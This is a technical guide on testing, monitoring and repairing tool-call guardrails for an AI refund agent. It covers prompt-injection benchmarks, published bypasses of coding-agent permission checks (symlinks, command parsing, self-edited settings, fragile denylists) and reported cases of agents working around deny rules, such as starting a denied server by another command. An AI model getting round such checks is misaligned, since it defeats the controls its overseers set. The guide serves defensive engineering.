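| Fault during a legitimate $40 refund | Expected result |
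|---|---|
| The policy engine doesn't answer in time | No refund |
| The order or payment database is unavailable | No refund |
| The engine's answer is unreadable | No refund |
| The hook script is missing | No refund |
| The payment succeeds but its confirmation gets lost | One refund, even after a retry, and $40 counted under R3 |

The same refund should work normally once the engineer has repaired the fault.

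The default on failure can differ between parts of one product. Arcjet's direct client times out after two seconds and returns "allow" with an error attached, so code that reads only the decision fails open. Its wrappers for agent software refuse to run the tool in that case. The shop should test the exact integration it uses.

If the test program crashes before it proposes the refund, the payment record is empty, just as it is after a successful block, so crashes need to be treated separately. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* counts such a run as no result.

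### Running the whole agent

The next tests use the real model, a test copy of the shop and a second language model that plays the customer. Some customers make ordinary requests and others try to break the rules. The tests need both kinds, because a guardrail layer that refuses everything would miss no violations but would also block ordinary requests.

A test of a guardrail configuration should count how often the agent proposes a forbidden call, how often the guardrail refuses one, and how often one runs. Without the first count, a test in which no forbidden call runs may not show whether the guardrail works, because the agent may never have proposed one. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under its default instructions, but often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification,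 so that inaction would hide fewer weaknesses.

The shop can measure how often the agent would break the rules without enforcement by having the checks record violations without blocking them. Hong and colleagues did this, although for some checks the model had to repeat its call with an extra argument. After each repetition, the software returned to the moment before the proposal and continued with the original call, so the measurement didn't affect the rest of the run.

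The shop's checks take most of their facts from the shop's own records, so the shop can usually skip the repetition and only log each decision. It still has to do this in the test copy, because logging doesn't block the forbidden refunds.

### What AgentDojo and τ²-bench measure

Public benchmarks offer ready-made agent runs. AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants text in the agent's data to make it pursue that goal. It has 949 pairs across office work, banking, travel and Slack, according to *SecOPD* (2026). AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that the benchmark determines attack success from the tool calls and the resulting state of the simulated services.

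τ²-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agent has a written policy and must either carry out a request correctly or refuse it. According to *PolicyGuide*, a run succeeds only if the final database is right and the conversation meets a set of written requirements. In the telecom tasks, some of the necessary steps are ones that only the customer can take.

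*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that fixed attacks like AgentDojo's had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A low score on the fixed attacks may therefore reflect the model more than the guardrail, so the shop should always compare it with the score from a run that has no guardrail.

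LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, from Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. In February 2026, *Benchmark Health Index* rated the airline tasks more resistant to saturation, scoring them 0.48 compared with 0.11 for telecom. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, has since corrected many of the original tasks, so older scores may not be comparable with new ones.

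Neither benchmark contains the shop's tools, records or limits. An agent could score perfectly on both while the shop's guardrail layer let a $240 refund through because its hook matched the wrong tool name. The shop can use the benchmarks to help choose a model, but it needs its own tests to check its configuration.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent completes 50 adversarial runs without a violation. The true violation rate could still be several percent. If each run has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*:

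| Independent runs, no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation in 3,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the violation rate to about 0.16%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean ten violations in 10,000 similar conversations.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conversations the shop cares about. Im's 2,160 conversations were 24 attempts at each of 90 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Running one scenario 3,000 times would therefore show little about other scenarios. Hong and colleagues paid about $80 for one pass through a benchmark of 50 to 300 tasks. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost between $800 and $4,800.

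A fixed rule doesn't need this kind of sampling. A program can test R2 on every amount from one cent to $1,000, with and without a valid approval, in 200,000 quick evaluations. If every answer is right, the rule has no errors in that range, and a solver like the one AWS uses for Cedar can cover all possible requests. These methods test only the rule, so the side-effect, fault and whole-agent tests are still needed to check whether the software supplies the right facts and whether every refund is submitted to the rule.

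### A dry run on live traffic

Test customers never behave exactly like real ones, so the shop should next evaluate the policy on live calls without enforcing it. AWS lets an engineer do this for one Cedar policy while the others remain active. AWS counts how often the new policy applied, how often it would have changed the decision, and how often its evaluation was incomplete.

AWS treats a sustained zero in the second count as a sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. This can mislead if the shop tests two new policies together, because AWS compares each one only with the active policies. Suppose one new policy permits store credit and another forbids amounts above $50. Default deny already blocks all store credit, so the $50 limit changes no decisions and its count stays at zero. Once the shop enforces both, the limit will block every credit above $50.

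A dry run also can't show how the agent would respond to a denial, because the call goes ahead. The refund tool's own checks should stay active during the dry run.

Someone then has to decide which logged blocks were right. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 calls, 20 of them dangerous, and makes errors at the rates Anthropic measured for its own judge, missing 17% of dangerous calls and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones.

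| | Dangerous calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 17 | 40 | 57 |
| Allowed | 3 | 9,940 | 9,943 |

Only about three in ten blocks are correct, although the judge is wrong about fewer than one call in 200. If half the calls were dangerous, as they might be in a test set, more than 99% of the same judge's blocks would be correct. The share of correct blocks in a test set therefore doesn't predict the share in live use. Sigdel and Baral's detector for leaked secrets had a similar problem. It found 87.5% of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of its alerts was correct.

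Missed violations are harder to find than false blocks. A random sample of 500 allowed calls would probably contain none of the three missed violations. For R1 to R4, the shop can instead search its payment records for every refund that broke a rule, such as one above $200 without an approval. For R6, it has to read chats, and it should start with those in which the agent mentioned compensation before the customer did.

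### After a change

A configuration that passed every test can stop working when something around it changes. If an engineer renames `amount_usd` and the policy still uses the old name, Cedar skips R2 and R3, and rows 5 and 8 fail. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) tests whether a suite can detect changes like this. The faults it introduces include a renamed parameter, a missing tool, a deleted policy clause and a conversation cut to its last four turns.

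| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A rule or limit | Decision table, mutants, replay |
| A tool or its arguments | Decision table, replay, faults in the check |
| The hook, gateway or agent software | Decision table with side effects, faults in the check |
| The agent's model | Whole-agent runs |
| The judge's model or instructions | Labelled chats, then a dry run |

Changing the model doesn't change how Cedar evaluates a given request, but the new model may propose different calls. The 3,000 clean runs with the old model are therefore little evidence of how the new one will behave. Assaraf recommends comparing the actions that different model versions take on the same facts.

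Changes to the policy can also break legitimate work in ways that single-call tests miss. *Agenra* (2026) checked all 21 sequences of up to two steps before and after a change that was supposed to permit more. The number of permitted sequences rose from 11 to 15, but one of the original 11 was no longer permitted. The shop's four original tools can form only 340 sequences of one to four calls, so whenever the shop changes the policy, it can run them all under the old and new versions with a few fixed sets of arguments and compare the results.

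## How guardrails are bypassed and how they misfire

Once the shop enforces its policy, it will learn of failures when an accountant finds a refund that should have gone to a manager for approval, or when a customer complains that the agent refused a legitimate one. In both cases, the engineer starts by comparing the decision log with the payment record. Each log entry needs the arguments the tool received, the facts the engine used and their sources, the rules behind the decision, and the policy version.

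Most published faults concern coding agents. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass the approval checks on agents' shell commands. Of these, 113 concerned the open-source agent OpenClaw and the other 58 ten products, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor.

### Six ways past a check

| Fault | What the records show | Repair |
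|---|---|---|
| The rule matches a call's text, not its effect | An allowed call, then a change that its text doesn't suggest | List the permitted arguments, or check where the effect happens |
| Another tool has the same effect | A change that the relevant rule never evaluated | Put the check at a point that all the tools share |
| The check and the tool interpret an argument differently | The logged target differs from the one that changed | Interpret the argument once and give both the result |
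| The agent can edit its own settings | Decisions become more permissive after a settings change | Keep the settings where the agent can't write |
| The rule's facts come from untrusted text | The logged facts contradict the shop's records | Take the facts from the records |
| The check fails open | An error, a timeout or no decision, then the change | Refuse the call on any error |

A pattern compares a command's words, but the command's effect also depends on its arguments. Claude Code's list of safe commands was so broad that an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025). Anthropic has since forced users off the affected versions. The same gap can appear without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user had denied a program to stop the agent from starting a server,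 but the agent started it with a command that didn't begin with the program's name.

Li measured this gap in eight coding agents by giving each command to the agent's own checker, running it separately in an isolated container, and recording what it changed. One test used 55 commands built from programs that normally only inspect files, with arguments that made them write files or start other programs. Every checker allowed some of them, from nine for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code. In Codex CLI, a matching allow rule also switched off the read-only sandbox. The sandbox alone had prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases, but the allow rules let 39 of the commands run without it. Li reported the new flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026, so some may still be open.

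Listing the permitted arguments works better than trying to list every dangerous one. Li's prototype, ShellPlan, accepts only listed arguments and then runs the exact interpretation it checked, without passing the text to a shell. It admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. Agents using it completed 74 of 100 legitimate tasks, compared with 93 without a guardrail, and smaller models accounted for most of the loss.

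A check can also fail because some calls never reach it, even if it correctly handles every call it receives. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by ahacker1, describes a confirmation for sensitive files that covered one way of editing them but not another. DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* reports a similar missed edit and recommends testing which tools a hook covers, what input it receives and what changes on disk.

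In other cases, the check and the tool receive the same argument but resolve it differently. A check that compares file names can approve a symbolic link that leads to a file it should block. Anthropic fixed one such bypass of Claude Code's deny rules in 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), and another in version 2.1.7, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). Until version 1.0.93, errors in parsing shell commands also let commands bypass Claude Code's read-only check, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025). Cursor's allow list missed commands nested inside others until version 1.3, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54131*.

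Such a mismatch can mislead a human reviewer too. In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported a symbolic-link flaw in six coding assistants. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) describes approval boxes that named a harmless file while the edit went to a sensitive one. One assistant, Windsurf, wrote the file before its approval buttons appeared. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Anthropic disputed that this was a flaw, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code resolve the link. The shop's managers should see the order and amount that the refund tool will use, not the model's description of them.

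Two other advisories show why the agent must not control its own limits:

- **Settings.** Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's sandbox failed to protect a settings file that didn't exist yet, so code inside the sandbox could create the file and add hooks that later ran outside it (NVD's *CVE-2026-25725*).
- **Facts.** Codex CLI could take the boundary of its writable area from a folder name that the model had generated, and since version 0.39.0 it has used the folder where the user started the session (NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*).

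Unusual input can also make a check fail. In April 2026 Anthropic fixed a flaw that weakened Claude Code's deny rules on very long chains of commands. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Claude Code fell back to an approval prompt, whereas Claw Times reports that it bypassed the rules silently.

A rule can also guard the wrong thing from the start. Bell Main (2026) describes in *Claude Code deny rules* how one dot in a path made a rule protect the wrong one of her two repositories. Her agent worked around the rule and told her it had done so. If a deny rule has never appeared in the log, perhaps no agent has tried the forbidden call, or perhaps the rule protects nothing. A test that proposes the forbidden call will show which explanation is correct.

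Repaired faults also tend to return in a new form. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes five advisories from four days in October 2026, each for a different product that checked something other than what it ran. Updates fixed four, but the developers of the fifth, Roo Code, had already discontinued it. In *Claude Code の拒否ルールを7つの形で測った*, suwa_nobu counted seven Claude Code releases with permission fixes in two weeks of September 2026, yet four of the seven gaps in the post's test remained. The shop already repeats some tests after an update, and it should add one for every fault it repairs.

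### What "69.0% to 98.6% fragile" means

In a study of CLAUDE.md files, Yan writes that "shipped command denylists are 69.0 to 98.6% fragile". Yan cites a review by Rashidi, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), but the measurement comes from Chen and Lin's *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026). Chen and Lin measured 1,709 denylists that users of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode had written for their own projects and published on GitHub, not lists that shipped with a product.

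Chen and Lin considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. A list counts as fragile for an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it but misses at least one other. Among the lists that blocked any command for a given operation, 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the operation. These figures are the share of lists with gaps, and don't measure how often attacks succeed or what share of dangerous commands a list misses.

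The researchers found the gaps by having a language model propose commands, which their software ran in a sandbox to confirm their effects. The reported gaps are therefore real, and there may be others that the model didn't propose. A list with one gap counts the same as a list with 200, although one gap is enough for an attacker who can read the list. Chen and Lin also infer what each list's author wanted to block from what the list does block. Someone who denies one notorious deletion command to prevent accidents counts as having tried to block all deletion, even though the list may serve its purpose well.

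They examined one list that ships with a product: the commands that Claude Code's auto mode always sends to its model judge because those commands can run any code. It also had a gap, but the percentages don't include this list.

The blocklists were more likely to miss less popular commands and commands with several uses, which list writers may leave out so that agents can still use them for harmless work. To block file reading completely on the researchers' test system, a list writer would have to add an average of 217 commands. It is easier to put the secret file where the agent's account can't read it.

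Cursor was phasing out its denylist, according to a reply in *Executes commands without permission*, a 2025 thread on the company's forum. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), Cursor told the security company that even the allow list was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended the sandbox instead.

### When the guardrail stops legitimate work

Stricter checks usually block more harmless commands. Li tested the agents' checkers on 968 dangerous commands and 161 harmless, read-only ones. The table omits Cline, which Li tested on the harmless commands with a different check.

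| Agent | Dangerous commands allowed | Harmless commands held up |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Codex CLI | 2.1% | 23.0% |
| Continue | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 1.9% |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 2.5% |

The three strictest checkers held up the most harmless work, but the trade-off between stopping dangerous commands and holding up harmless ones varies by checker. Gemini CLI allowed only two percentage points more of the dangerous commands than Codex CLI and held up about a sixth as many harmless ones. A team with many false blocks may therefore be able to remove most of them without losing much protection.

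| Misfire | What the log shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A deny rule covers too much | One rule causes many denials, and reviewers overturn most of them | Narrow the tool, target or condition |
| A rule is out of date | Denials increase after a tool or limit changes | Give each rule an owner and a date for re-testing |
| The check lacks a fact | The shop's records would have justified the call | Supply the fact |
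| The refusal has no useful reason | The agent gives up or tries unrelated calls | Name the rule and a permitted next step |
| The agent keeps retrying | The same call gets the same refusal several times | Pass the case to a person after a fixed number |
| People widen or disable the protection | New allow rules follow a run of denials, or the denials suddenly stop | Repair the false block, or add a narrow exception with an end date |

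When approval prompts interrupt developers' work, developers may turn them off and then miss a real violation. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who ran coding agents without approval prompts for this reason. Their machines held credentials for a production database, and two of the agents deleted temporary tables there. The developers had meant to delete those tables, so no harm followed, but no check would have stopped the agents from deleting a critical one.

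A new alert for that one command wouldn't solve the problem, because the next task could damage the database in another way. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access by default and a separate approval for changes to production. Before closing the case, the team should test every affected setup and confirm that the change itself is blocked or needs approval. The account is anonymised and can't show how common the problem is.

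Broad permissions seem to be common. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from GitHub and found developers granting extensive rights to download web content and to read, write and delete files without asking. The files don't show whether developers did this because of false blocks. Approval fatigue or convenience could also explain it.

### One developer's 118 failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, an October 2026 case study by the independent researcher Hassan Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, records what went wrong over six weeks in a repository that held his job search, language study and paperwork. It includes the problems that the fixes caused. Three agent tools edited the repository under one set of rules. A hook checked shell commands before they ran, and another program checked every commit, or saved set of changes.

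| Category | Failures | Known to have recurred after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 |
| Failure of the agent software or model provider | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 14 | 5 |
| Synchronisation | 6 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 |
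| Total | 118 | 39 |

Only 14 of the 118 failures were risky actions, broken rules or risks to secrets, which are the main targets of a guardrail on tool calls. Stale documentation was the most common failure, with 48 cases, partly because he ran two thorough audits on one day that accounted for 35 of them. For 71 of the 118, it was too early or the records were too thin to tell whether the problem came back.

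In 74 Claude Code sessions, the command hook blocked all four attempts to overwrite shared history by force and 13 of 19 commands that delete whole folders. The paper doesn't report whether the other six deletions were legitimate, so 13 of 19 isn't a detection rate.

The hook searched a command's raw text, so it blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command. The same false block recurred weeks later. The hook also missed a real destructive command when an extra option separated the words in its pattern. Both errors came from matching raw text, and a longer pattern would not reliably fix either. The hook needs to split the command into a program, its options and its quoted text before applying the rule.

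Some fixes caused new failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a timer to synchronise the repository in the background so that agents wouldn't edit outdated copies. The synchronisation also ran while agents were working and set aside unsaved changes 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts. He then added a lock that pauses it during a session. Another time, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file but then wrote it into the log entry about the removal, which the secret scanner didn't cover.

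The commit check shows that a refusal can help an agent fix its mistake if it explains what is wrong. In a replay of an old failure without the check, agents added a new component but left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs. With the check, the first commit attempt failed with a message that listed the lines to fix and the correct number. The agent then fixed every count in both runs that attempted the task. ActPlane's explanations had a similar effect on a larger set of tasks.

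A third run with the check never started the task because a different rule told agents to put off optional work when a deadline was near. The replay used an old copy of the repository, but the agents took the date from the computer's clock, so the old deadlines looked urgent. The rule's wording was fine, but this mismatch in dates caused it to stop seven of the 30 main replay runs.

Some rules may also be unnecessary with newer models. In three of the four replayed tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed, the old failure didn't happen even without its fix. But no run attempted the destructive command that the command hook was meant to stop, so these results don't justify deleting the hook. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model made each rule necessary and retesting the rule after an upgrade.

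All of this comes from the practice of one person, who designed the setup, wrote most of the fixes, chose the replays and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures. The categories are a useful checklist for the shop, but its own failures may not fall into them in the same proportions.

### A payment that escaped R2

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `exchange_item`, which swaps one product for another and pays back any difference in price. A weekly search of the payment records finds $260 paid without a manager's approval:

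```
10:14:02  exchange_item  order=A-1077  new_item=K-05   allow  rule=exchanges
10:14:03  payment        order=A-1077  amount=$260.00
```

The customer had exchanged a $310 coffee machine for a $50 kettle. The engine evaluated the call, received the right arguments and reported no error, so the fault must be in the policy. R2 applies only to `issue_refund`, so it did not cover the exchange. Default deny had blocked the new tool until an engineer added a permit for exchanges without extending the prohibitions to them.

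The call also contains no amount, because the tool works out the difference after the check. A corrected R2 therefore needs a new fact. The shop's software now calculates the payment first, gives it to Cedar as `payout_cents`, and passes the same figure to the tool. The schema puts both tools in a group called `pays_customer`, and R2 applies to the group:

```
// R2, first correction
forbid (
  principal,
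  action in Action::"pays_customer",
  resource
)
when { context.payout_cents > 20000 }
unless {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.role == "manager" &&
  context.approval.call_id == context.call_id
};
```

R1, R3 and R4 named the same single tool, so they need the same change. Management also has to confirm that a price difference counts as a refund and decide whether compensation belongs in the group.

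| New test | Decision | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange with a $200 difference | Allow | One exchange, one $200 payment |
| Exchange with a $260 difference | Ask | No exchange, no payment, one case for a manager |

To catch new tools that are missing from the group, another test lists every tool that can reach the payment service and fails if any of them isn't in it. The engineer also searches the records for earlier exchanges that paid more than $200, in case the one already found wasn't the first.

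### An approved refund that the shop kept refusing

The customer with the broken $240 coffee machine complains that a manager approved the refund but the agent still won't issue it. The log supports the complaint:

```
14:02:11  toolu_07  issue_refund  A-1042  $240.00  ask  rule=R2
14:20:40  approval  manager       A-1042  $240.00  call=toolu_07
14:31:05  toolu_19  issue_refund  A-1042  $240.00  ask  rule=R2
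14:31:22  toolu_20  issue_refund  A-1042  $240.00  ask  rule=R2
14:31:39  toolu_21  issue_refund  A-1042  $240.00  ask  rule=R2
```

The customer had closed the chat before the manager answered, and the shop's software had discarded the waiting call. When the customer came back, the model proposed the refund again in a call with a new identifier. The manager's approval was valid only for the first call, `toolu_07`, so R2 didn't accept it for the new one.

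The model couldn't tell from the refusal message, "Refunds above $200 need a manager", that an approval existed but didn't match. So it tried twice more, and each attempt opened another case for the manager.

R2 tied the approval to one call so that nobody could use it for a different refund. The correction has to keep that protection while allowing a second attempt at the same refund. The new `unless` clause compares the order and the amount, and requires that nobody has used the approval yet:

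```
// R2, second correction
unless {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.role == "manager" &&
  context.approval.order == resource &&
  context.approval.payout_cents == context.payout_cents &&
  !context.approval.used
};
```

The schema needs the new fields, and so does the hypothetical approval that the software uses to decide whether to ask a manager. When the software reserves the amount under R3, it marks the real approval as used in the same database operation. If the payment fails, it releases the reserved amount and the approval together.

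The engineer also adds the reason to each refusal: the approval is missing, is for a different amount, or has already been used. The software now adds a repeated request to the manager's open case instead of starting a new one. After a second identical refusal, it stops further attempts and tells the customer that a person will reply.

Each new test starts with a manager's approval for a $240 refund on order A-1042:

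| New test | Decision | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same refund under a new call identifier | Allow | One $240 refund, approval marked as used |
| Another $240 refund on A-1042 after the first is paid | Ask | Still one refund |
| A $250 refund on A-1042 | Ask | No refund |
| A $240 refund on the customer's other order | Ask | No refund |

The old rule fails the first test. Each of the other three tests covers one condition in the new rule (the check for earlier use, the amount or the order) and fails if someone later removes that condition.
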